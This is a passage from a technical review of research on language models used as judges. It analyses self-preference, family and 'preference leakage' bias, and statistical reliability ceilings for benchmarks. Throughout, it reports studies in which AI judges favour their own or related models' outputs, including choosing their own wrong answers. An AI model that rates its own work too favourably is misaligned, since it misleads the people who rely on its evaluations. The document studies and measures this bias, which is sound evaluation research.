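Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to the drop in recognition, but the numbers fit that explanation poorly. Mistral improved most as a judge, yet its recognition fell by only about one point. This comparison is loose because the recognition figures cover all pairs, not only those in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Their experiment with computer code allows a closer comparison. After another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's code without changing what it did, Llama chose GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct program over its own faulty one 55 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Its recognition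 of its own code in those pairs hardly changed, going from 13.6 to 14.3 percent. These percentages come from only about 22 pairs, but they suggest that restyling can reduce a model's preference for its own work without reducing recognition.

Familiarity would explain this better. Replacing a word with a synonym makes the text less like what the judge would have written, and Mahbub and Feng took the idea of such swaps from software that detects AI text by this kind of change in perplexity. Their experiment therefore doesn't separate the two causes.

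Another of their experiments is a problem for both. They had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own style. This increased self-preference, when it should have reduced it. They argue that with the difference in style gone, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which in these cases was the wrong one. Wording still had some effect. The three strongest judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct answer when the researchers attached the judge's own explanation to it.

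Chae and colleagues count their blind round as evidence against familiarity, because each model has its own pattern of choices yet showed no overall preference for it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because perplexity depends on wording and none of the models wrote any of the 200 sentences. The design therefore removes most of the familiarity needed to test the theory. The familiarity that remains is closer to the agreement that Mahbub and Feng describe, since a judge sees the choices it would make itself. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick make highly recognisable selections, so they should be the best places to look for such an effect, but Llama gives nearly every selection the same score.

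## Nine judges score 42 systems

The KAIST regression had no term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular model's work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimates this term from about 350,000 judgments and calculates how much it limits what a benchmark can measure.

The targets are 42 "systems", made by running 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a screened set, which Anand built from questions on which a few pilot systems had scored very differently. The screened set has a slightly different group of systems. Six of the judges are current models, three from each of two developers. The other three are a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind that many published studies used,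 and a duplicate of one of the six, reached through a different provider.

### Generalizability theory

Anand's method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to study how reliable measurements are. Classical test theory divides a score into a true score and a single error. Generalizability theory splits the error among its sources, called facets, such as the examiners and the exam questions. Researchers estimate how much variance each facet contributes, then use those estimates to predict how reliable an average score would be with a different number of examiners or questions.

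Educational researchers usually measure people this way. Anand measures systems, so the main terms match those of the social relations model:

| Term in Anand's model | What it captures | Social relations model |
|---|---|---|
| System | How well a system scores with all judges on all questions | Target effect |
| Judge | How generously a judge scores all systems | Leniency |
| System × judge | A judge's particular reaction to one system, across all questions | Relationship effect |
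| System × question | A system's particular strength or weakness on one question | – |
| System × question × judge | A judge's particular reaction to one answer | – |
| Repeat | The change when the same judge scores the same answer again | Error |

Two more terms cover a question's difficulty and a judge's strictness on that question. Both affect every system equally.

Whether leniency counts as error depends on how the scores are used. A lenient examiner can help candidates reach a fixed pass mark, but does not change their order if the same examiners grade everyone. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls error in a score's level "absolute error" and error in the differences between scores "relative error". In its example, a writing test with three prompts and two raters has a reliability of .68 when the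 level matters and .74 when only the differences do.

Subtracting one score from another shows why. Averaged over a great many questions, the scores that judge *i* gives to systems A and B differ by

$$y_{iA} - y_{iB} = (t_A - t_B) + (r_{iA} - r_{iB})$$

The judge's leniency raises both scores equally, so it cancels when they are compared. The relationship effects remain, because each is specific to one judge and one system. Suppose a judge scores every system a point too high and adds another half point for A. If B is equally good, A still leads by half a point, however many questions they answer. According to *Interrater Reliability for Interdependent Social Network Data* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025), part of the leniency variance returns as error when different human raters score different targets, and that part grows as the overlap between raters shrinks.

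### The ceiling on a single judge

With *Q* questions, *J* judges and *R* runs per answer, the error variance for comparing systems is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{sq}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sqj}}{QJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{QJR} \qquad\qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

where *s* stands for system, *q* for question, *j* for judge and *e* for error. The relationship variance is σ²<sub>sj</sub>, and it is the only term that *Q* does not divide. With one judge and unlimited questions, the other three terms shrink to nothing, which leaves

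$$\text{highest possible reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

Anand says the algebra is standard and that the contribution lies in applying it to benchmarks with AI judges. For MT-Bench and the nine judges, the system variance is 0.044, the system × question variance 0.286 and the three-way variance 0.267. The published reliabilities imply about 0.029 for the relationship variance and 0.10 for error. With one judge and one run per answer, the formula then gives:

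| Questions | System × question | Relationship | Three-way and error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0095 | 0.0293 | 0.0122 | .46 |
| 300 | 0.0010 | 0.0293 | 0.0012 | .58 |
| 3,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0293 | 0.0001 | .60 |

A hundred times as many questions raise the reliability from .46 to .60, and it can go no higher. The conventional minimum is .80.

Adding judges has a similar limit. Anand calculates that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach .80 with 30 questions and three runs. With only 30 questions, even an unlimited panel would reach only about .82, because more judges do not reduce the system × question term. The number of judges is so high because the target is close to that limit. Given the same variances, about six judges are enough with 60 questions, and about five with MT-Bench's full 80. Anand recommends adding judges before questions once a benchmark has a modest number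 of questions, but 30 seems to be too few for that advice. As the number of calls rises from 120 to 1,080, Anand's best allocations for MT-Bench increase both, from 30 questions and four judges to 108 questions and ten judges.

Repeated runs help least because *R* divides only the error variance, and a single run per answer was the best choice at every budget Anand tested. The error variance almost went unmeasured because the gateway that passed requests to the models had stored earlier responses, and at first it returned identical copies for 99.8 percent of the repeats. The judges looked perfectly consistent until the response identifiers showed that the responses were copies. A cache like this would not change the ceiling, because the hidden error would become part of the three-way term, but it would wrongly suggest that a judge always gives the same answer the same score. Genuine reruns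 in *The Coin Flip Judge* gave single scores a reliability of only .58 for one judge and .77 for the other.

Researchers who use only one judge cannot detect the ceiling, because their estimate of system variance includes the relationship variance and separating the two requires a second judge. NCME calls this "the problem of one". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about using a single judge with a single prompt wording, where no later statistic can separate the resulting errors from the other components. With the MT-Bench variances above, a one-judge study would find a reliability of .77 at 30 questions and .97 at 300, but the figures for generalizing to other judges are .46 and .58.

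Whether .97 is wrong depends on what the researchers claim. If they want to know only which system this judge scores higher, the judge's preferences are part of what they are measuring, and the ceiling no longer applies. In the NCME example, treating the three writing prompts as the only ones of interest raises the reliability from .74 to .88. A leaderboard that always uses the same judge can therefore be highly reproducible, but it ranks systems by that judge's preferences. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers who study reliability between raters can rarely, if ever, justify treating their raters as the only ones that matter.

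The ceiling may also be too low for rankings. Anand's model, like the basic social relations model, has no slope for each judge, so differences in score spread count as relationship variance even when judges rank the systems identically. The five-model MT-Bench table in *CyclicJudge* gives a ceiling of about .70 by the same formula, yet slopes explained nearly all of its relationship effects. It is unclear how much of Anand's relationship variance comes from these differences in spread.

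### Six judges or nine

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges are in the panel:

| Question set | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for .80 | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | .929 | 1 | .746 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | .918 | 1 | .792 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .829 | 3 | .706 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | .798 | 5 | .600 | 25 |

In generalizability theory, reliability describes how well a result would hold up with other judges of the same kind, so researchers must specify the kind. Including a weak judge assumes that someone might use one that bad. On MT-Bench, dropping the older model raises the ceiling from .600 to .649, and dropping the weak one raises it to .691. Keeping only the six current judges raises it to .798, and relationship variance falls from two-thirds of the system variance to a quarter. Anand treats the six-judge result as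 the main one because nobody would choose the other three judges for a real evaluation.

Anand also concludes that a single current judge still cannot reach .80 on MT-Bench, but the data are compatible with a ceiling above or below .80. The estimated ceiling is 0.002 short of that threshold, with a 95 percent interval from .68 to .87.

The choice of targets matters just as much. On MT-Bench, 55.7 percent of the system variance lies between prompt configurations of the same model. If the aim is to compare models, the nine-judge ceiling falls from .600 to .404. The 42 systems also range from 2024 models to the current frontier, so they are easier to tell apart than the close competitors in most published comparisons. Neighbouring systems in the top ten differ by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, and a single judge would misorder them 45 to 49 percent of the time.

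Changing the scoring instructions can raise the ceiling even with the same judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own prompt, its 1-to-10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from .623 to .798, and the number of judges needed to reach .80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to three. (The six-judge figure is also .798, by coincidence.) The prompt, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment doesn't identify which of them helped.

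To compare these limits with published claims, Anand calculates the smallest difference that a study can detect, 1.96 × √(2σ²<sub>δ</sub>). For one judge on MT-Bench's 80 questions, it is 0.54 points on the five-point scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from papers are smaller, with a median of 0.17. This test may be too strict, because it assumes that a judge's reactions to the two systems are unrelated. Papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge that overrates one may well overrate the other. Part of the relationship effect would then cancel, so a study could detect a smaller improvement.

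The reliability of a single human rater is limited in the same way. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries rated by people, relationship variance is 7 to 13 percent of system variance for AI judges, 34 percent for experts and 67 percent for crowd workers. The formula therefore gives a highest possible reliability of .88 to .93 for a single AI judge, .75 for an expert and .60 for a crowd worker. But judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and 10 articles raised reliability from .711 to .959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from .596 to .710. The larger panel was no better at identifying the experts' top three systems.

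### Choosing the better of two answers

Pointwise judging means scoring answers one at a time, and pairwise judging means voting between two answers. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o mini's answers to the same questions, twice in each order. For the 11 systems with complete data, the variance in win rates was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 for relationship effects. The ceiling is therefore 0.0801/(0.0801 + 0.0011), or .986, with an interval from .934 to 1.

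Pairwise judging removes leniency and some differences in score spread, since a judge that would give both answers a 4 must now choose the better one. Comparing every system with the same opponent, GPT-4o mini, also helps. If a judge particularly disfavors GPT-4o mini's answers, all the systems win more often with that judge, and the effect largely cancels when they are compared. However, a judge's preference for one system's answers, including its own, still affects the comparison. The votes also don't show whether either answer is good enough to use.

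Anand concludes that the low ceiling is specific to pointwise scoring, not general to AI judges, and notes that the lower ends of the pairwise intervals are above every pointwise ceiling in that comparison (.600 to .798). But six current judges reached .829 to .929 on the other three question sets, so the pairwise advantage over a well-chosen pointwise setup is smaller and less certain.

The ceiling is near 1 partly because the systems' win rates range so widely, from 10 to 87 percent. One judge can still fail to separate similar systems. With a relationship variance of 0.0011, it could not reliably detect a gap of less than about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited questions. The 53 win-rate improvements that Anand found in published papers have a median of 7.0 points, and 37 of them are too small for a single judge to detect with the usual number of questions.

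Pairwise judging also introduces a new bias. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so the comparison would still be unfair if every system's answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

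### Self-ratings and related judges

Anand's design estimates relationship variance precisely but provides little information about how judges are rated when they are the targets. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, describe several measures that need people who are both judges and targets, including the two kinds of reciprocity and the agreement between self-ratings and target effects. At most eight of Anand's 14 models could also be judges, which is too few to estimate either kind of reciprocity well. The other models give no ratings, so they have no self-ratings and no leniency to compare with their target effects.

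Anand finds that self-preference explains only 0.8 to 4.8 percent of the relationship variance, and calls it real but small. But this share depends on the number of self-ratings as well as the size of the effect, and at most 27 of the 378 pairings between the nine judges and 42 systems match a judge with its own model. Even if judges gave themselves an extra 0.15 points in all 27, this would account for only 5 or 6 percent of the relationship variance on MT-Bench. Yet 0.15 points is nearly as large as the median published improvement on that benchmark, so a self effect that explains little of the variance could still change a close ranking.

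Anand ran a separate panel of five judges with downloadable weights and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. The ratio was 2.92 before adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, so some of the apparent disagreement came from score spread. The estimate is rough, since five judges form only ten pairs and one family had a single member. It measures disagreement between judges and does not show whether they favour models from their own family.

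Panels of related judges contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests, and a duplicate adds almost nothing. Switching the duplicated judge to another provider produced only 1.4 to 5.0 percent as much disagreement as switching to a different current model. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed. Related judges agree sooner, partly because they share preferences, and unrelated judges may not agree with them.

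### Twelve judges grade human essays

Leniency cancels out in Anand's comparisons, but it matters when the score itself has consequences, as in an exam. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Essays are scored from 0 to 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they come from essay-correction websites that do not identify the graders, but the gap between the judges does not depend on them.

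The repeated scores separate relationship effects from error:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge (leniency) | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay (relationship effect) | 14.3% |
| Repeat (error) | 7.8% |

With one judge and unlimited reruns, these figures imply a reliability of about .80 for the differences between essays on one topic but only .64 for their actual marks, almost entirely because some judges are more lenient than others. Trained people differ much less in leniency. On a set of English essays that each had two human graders, the graders' averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent.

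Educational researchers often estimate strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, and Sunkavalli did so here. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \text{quality} - \text{severity} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{threshold}_c$$

Severity is leniency with the sign reversed, measured in log-odds of giving the next higher score. The strictest and most lenient judges differ by 2.72 units, so the most lenient judge's odds of giving an essay the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 15 times the strictest judge's. Because the model works with odds, its predictions stay within the scale, which avoids the problem that Gemini's scores near 10 caused on MT-Bench. But the model has no relationship effect, so judge-specific reactions end up in the residual. Since every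 judge scored every essay, plain averages put the judges in the same order of severity.

Correcting for severity does not make AI judges agree with people about quality. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to SummEval ratings from 17 AI judges and from eight human raters, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated only .37. The match improved to a rank correlation of .69 when they included only the human experts and the seven largest models.

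Correlation with human scores, a common way to choose a judge, cannot detect severity, because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. All 12 essay judges had correlations between .47 and .56, although some differed in severity by more than 200 points. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, taking the human scores as correct. Sunkavalli then adjusted its scores by their average gap from the human scores on 100 essays. Wrong failures fell to 10 percent of all essays, but wrong passes rose from 1 to 16 percent. A quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark, because subtracting the leniency doesn't remove the relationship effects.

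A judge's severity can also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, a drop that a school comparing two years of results could mistake for a decline in writing. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the judges' order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but changed it more in English (.56). On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were stricter with better essays, so a single correction would not suit every student.

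Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. Agreement was measured with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements most and equals 1 for perfect agreement. After the correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029, and chance could produce one of up to 0.107. Sunkavalli therefore found no effect, though the test could have missed one smaller than about 0.11.

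That result concerns the ranking of judges. The essay study could not test a ranking of AI models because people wrote all the essays, so no judge rated its own work or a related model's. The study's relationship variance also differs from the term that sets Anand's ceiling. It describes judges' reactions to single essays, whereas a ranking of models depends on reactions to a writer that persist across many pieces of work.

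## Nine judges compared with human ratings

The nine judges in *Play Favorites* also scored their own work, unlike Sunkavalli's essay graders. Spiliopoulou and colleagues gave 596 questions and summarizing tasks to three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral models. Each model then scored all 5,364 answers for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. Three trained people also scored every answer, and the average of their scores is the reference score.

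### The regression

In this report's notation, the score that judge *i* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*, on quality *d*, is

$$y_{ijqd} = \alpha + \delta_i + \beta_i\,h_{jqd} + \gamma_i\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(i)}\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{ijqd}$$

The terms in brackets equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise.

| Term | What it measures | Its part in the social relations model |
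|---|---|---|
| δ | The judge's general level | Leniency |
| β | How far the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one | Slope (score spread) |
| *h* | The human score for that answer | Target quality |
| γ | The judge's bonus for its own answers | Self effect |
| λ | The bonus for other models in the judge's family | Family preference |
| η | A shift for the quality being scored | – |
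| ε | Everything else | Other relationship effects, and error |

The regression removes leniency and score spread before it estimates the self effect. It also measures the quality of each answer, whereas a round robin gives each model a single target effect.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues publish the estimates as a chart with 90 percent intervals, not as a table of numbers. They describe them as follows:

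| Judge | Self effect | Family preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Positive | Positive |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Near zero | Positive |
| Claude v2 | Near zero | Positive |
| Llama 3 70B | Small | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Negative (interval excludes zero) | None |
| Mistral Large | Small | None |
| Mistral 7B | Small | None |

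The self effects are around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1. Most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1.00, so a difference of 0.02 can change which of two models ranks higher. The effects are larger for open-ended questions than for summaries. They remain when the analysis controls for answer length and when it uses a regression designed for ordered categories.

Noise in the human scores is a more serious problem. The three raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), averages only .28, which implies a reliability of about .54 for their mean. A noisy reference score flattens the slope, and the quality that the slope misses ends up in the self effect:

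$$\text{estimated } \gamma_i = \gamma_i + \beta_i\,(1 - \text{reliability})\,(\text{quality of own answers} - \text{quality of others' answers})$$

If a model's answers are truly 0.03 better than the rest and its slope is 1, it will show a self effect of about 0.014 even if it is unbiased, and a weak model will show a negative one. This fits the result for Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest models, but doesn't explain why the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favours itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variation among raters could inflate their estimates. When they dropped the answers of the two weakest models, the self effects shrank slightly, as this explanation predicts, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant.

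The intervals also share the KAIST regression's weakness, because each judge's self effect comes from a single judge-target pair, no matter how many scores that pair has.

### When people and models use different yardsticks

A round robin estimates quality from the other judges' ratings, so it counts any taste they all share as quality. *PRIMEAPE*, which compares 12 judges with people in seven languages, gives reason to worry about this. Its five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (.46 versus .28, where 0 is chance). Judges also picked the longer answer more often than people did, 64.9 percent of the time on average versus 60.2 percent.

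In a hypothetical panel, model A writes long answers and B, C and D write short ones:

| Rated by | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8.5** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B, C and D (each) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| People | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The round-robin formula gives a group mean of 7.5, a leniency of zero for every judge and a target effect of +1.5 for A. A's predicted self-rating is therefore 9, and its actual self-rating is 8.5, so its self effect is −0.5. Compared with the human scores, A rates the other models exactly as people do and itself 1.5 points higher, so its self effect is +1.5.

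Whether A overrates its own work depends on why people gave it a 7. If the extra length is padding, A overrates its work, though less than B, C and D overrate it. If the long answers contain correct detail that people skipped, A underrates its work. The regression would count the +1.5 as self-bias and leave the other judges' +2 for the same answers in the residual, so a positive γ may reflect a preference that all the judges share.

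Human ratings help only if the scale measures the same thing for people and models, which is doubtful for faithfulness in *Play Favorites*. Human raters rated how much of an answer's information came from the source, and could mark the question as not applicable. The judges' prompt defined an answer as unfaithful only if it contradicted the source, or if it departed from the source when the task required sticking to it. The judges had no "not applicable" option. Llama 3 8B's negative self effect is largest on faithfulness, where human raters saw hardly any difference between the models. The different wording may partly explain this effect.

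As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from one family, after removing that family's answers and judgments from the data. The results were similar, so quirks of the human raters are less likely to explain them. But using AI judges as the reference reintroduces the problem of shared taste.

*PRIMEAPE* reports how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, minus the same excess for six unrelated judges. On any comparison that all of them judged, the human label cancels:

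(judge − people) − (unrelated judges − people) = judge − unrelated judges

Although this measure uses human labels, it is close to what a round robin would give. In the hypothetical panel, it would be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

### Subtracting gold judgments

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replace people with three other language models. A judge votes between its own answer and a competitor's, and so do GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose combined vote is the "gold judgment". The DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate:

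$$\text{DBG} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(\text{quality gap} + \text{bias}) - \sigma(\text{quality gap})\big]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 percent of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time, so Qwen seems to favour itself when compared with Llama. But the gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, more often than Qwen did, which gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points.

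The method assumes that a judge is biased only towards its own answers, never for or against the competitor's, and that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out. If the three gold judges share a preference, this method, too, counts it as quality. Chen and colleagues compared the gold votes with human votes on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The overall win rates were close, at 66 and 63 percent, but the votes matched on only 74 of the pairs.

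Voting removes leniency, but score spread still affects the DBG score. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad votes almost at random, so its own answers win about half the time, however poor they are. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has a DBG score of 41.7 points when paired with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A judge that flipped a coin would get the same score if the gold judges preferred its answers 8.3 percent of the time.

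The score falls to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But the larger model may score lower because it is better at telling answers apart. To test this, the small judge could vote on pairs that don't include its own answers, since a poor judge would overrate the weaker answer there too.

Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of chats. The two models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own versions, which were trained on different data. Perhaps training on the same data makes models similar enough to rate each other's answers almost as highly as their own, which would lower measured self-preference.

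### Family preference as a block

If related models are next to each other in the rows and columns of a judge-by-target table, family preference appears as a square block of positive relationship effects around the diagonal. For a family of three, the block contains three self effects on the diagonal and six cells off it, where the models rate one another.

Real blocks are uneven. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of 12 pairings between a judge and a related or identical model show a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points:

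| Judge | Model judged | Preference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Itself | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Itself | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 | 3.7 to 7.0 |

A single coefficient for the whole GPT family, like λ in *Play Favorites*, would average GPT-5's bias toward GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini's bias against it. A block also doesn't require related models to agree with each other in general. In *PRIMEAPE*, related judges agreed barely more than unrelated ones (.30 vs. .29), although Anand's families did differ.

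### Twelve models score one another's captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for blocks in a larger table. Twelve models that can read images each captioned 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

Their method, Philautia-Eval, standardizes the table of average scores in two steps:

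$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \text{mean of judge } i\text{'s scores}}{\text{SD of judge } i\text{'s scores}} \qquad\qquad \phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean of } z \text{ for target } j}{\text{SD of } z \text{ for target } j}$$

The first step removes leniency and gives all judges the same spread, and the second removes the target effect. The remainder is a relationship effect, measured in units of how much the judges disagree about that target. The diagonal holds the self scores, and all 12 are positive, both with and without reference captions. If each were as likely to be negative as positive, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,000 tries.

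The sizes of the self scores are harder to interpret. With 12 judges, no score can exceed √11, or 3.32, so the highest, InternVL2.5-8B's 3.02, is close to the maximum. InternVL's rating of its own captions is far outside the other judges' ratings, but even a small bias could produce this score if the other judges nearly agree. One unusual judge can also change another model's self score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low (−3.25) that it widened the spread of ratings for those captions and lowered Qwen's self score to 0.49, compared with 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 is excluded.

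Self scores also depend on the task. Removing the reference captions lowered Molmo's self score from 2.62 to 0.86 and raised DeepSeek-VL2's from 1.33 to 2.00. All the averages include self scores. Judges whose scores have equal spread can still have different slopes, since a judge's scores can vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality.

Four of the models are built on Qwen language models. Of the 12 scores these four give one another, nine are positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. Each target's scores sum to zero and the self scores are positive, so the scores between different models must be negative on average, which makes nine more striking. But the test ignores the sizes of the scores, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favour each other.

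LLaVA-1.5 favours its two successors, at 1.40 and 1.30. The newer one, LLaVA-OneVision, belongs to the LLaVA line by training but uses a Qwen language model, so a judge on a panel may belong to more than one family.

Koyama and colleagues also combined five of the judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. The combined judge's preference for InternVL's captions was 0.34, compared with 3.03 for InternVL itself when it judged without references. The combined judge agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one caption benchmark and slightly less on another.

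### Judges and their students

Families differ in many ways at once, so a block can't show what causes the preference. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, created the relationship themselves. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The two teachers then judged the two students' answers to new questions:

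| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score is based on the relative difference between each judge's win rate for its own student and the two judges' average for that student. This difference is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 for GPT-4o and (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05 for Gemini, and their mean gives a score of 18.4 percent.

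Leniency and the students' target effects cancel in this comparison, leaving only relationship effects. Score spread can't explain the result either, because the judges ranked the students in opposite orders, while a difference in spread would change only the size of the gap between them. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased, because the whole difference could come from one of them. Li and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 of the questions and found that Gemini favoured its own student most, while Llama 3.3 70B, a third teacher, favoured its own least.

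They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These scores average two benchmarks:

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
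| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A judge therefore favoured its student's student almost as much as its own student, while coming from the same company had little effect when the models were only distantly related. The table covers only GPT-4o and Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was about zero even when each judge had trained its student directly. Perhaps neither judge favours its own student, or perhaps the students' answers are so alike that both judges like both students.

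The judges could not pick out their own students; their accuracies ranged from 30 to 53 percent. A small classifier told three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, so the students did have distinct styles. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. A judge can favour a text without identifying its source, as in the restyling experiments with self-preference.

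### How a family distorts the panel

Suppose *k* of the *n* models in a round robin are related, and each adds *f* points to its ratings of the others. Putting those ratings through the round-robin formula raises the relatives' target effects, compared with those of equally good outsiders, by

$$\frac{k-1}{n-2}\,f$$

If three of eight models are relatives and give one another a half-point bonus, each relative gains 0.17 points over every outsider. If seven of the eight were relatives, the one outsider would trail each of them by the full half point.

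The relatives also look 0.17 points more lenient than the outsiders. The formula therefore predicts high ratings between them, and in the panel of eight the half-point bonus appears as relationship effects of only 0.24. Similarly, on the diagonal, a relative that also gives itself an extra half point would show a self effect of 0.24, while an outsider with no self-preference would show one of 0.07. The relatives' favouritism raises their ranking and makes their self-preference look less than half its real size.

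Human reference scores avoid this distortion because the related models have no part in setting them. Without human scores, a researcher can still drop the ratings that related models give one another, but this leaves few ratings in a panel with many related models.

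## Votes on questions with known answers

The methods above use people or other models to measure quality because captions and open-ended chats have no answer key. In mathematics problems and coding tasks, which do have a key, when one of two answers is right and the other wrong, a judge's vote for its own answer is justified if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and call the justified votes "legitimate".

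In one study, 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Most of the strong judges' votes for themselves were justified. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on a MATH500 problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 96.6 percent of the time.

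That figure is a weaker measure of judging than it seems, because a judge that voted for itself every time would also look justified if it usually had the right answer. The harmful votes are more informative because they come only from questions that the judge got wrong and the other model got right. On those questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86 percent of the time in MATH500 and 73 percent in MMLU. Better models tended to do this more often, which Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

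### Why wrong answers and bad votes go together

A model that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to tell a right solution from a wrong one. All of its own wrong answers are to problems it failed to solve, while some of other models' wrong answers are to problems it can solve.

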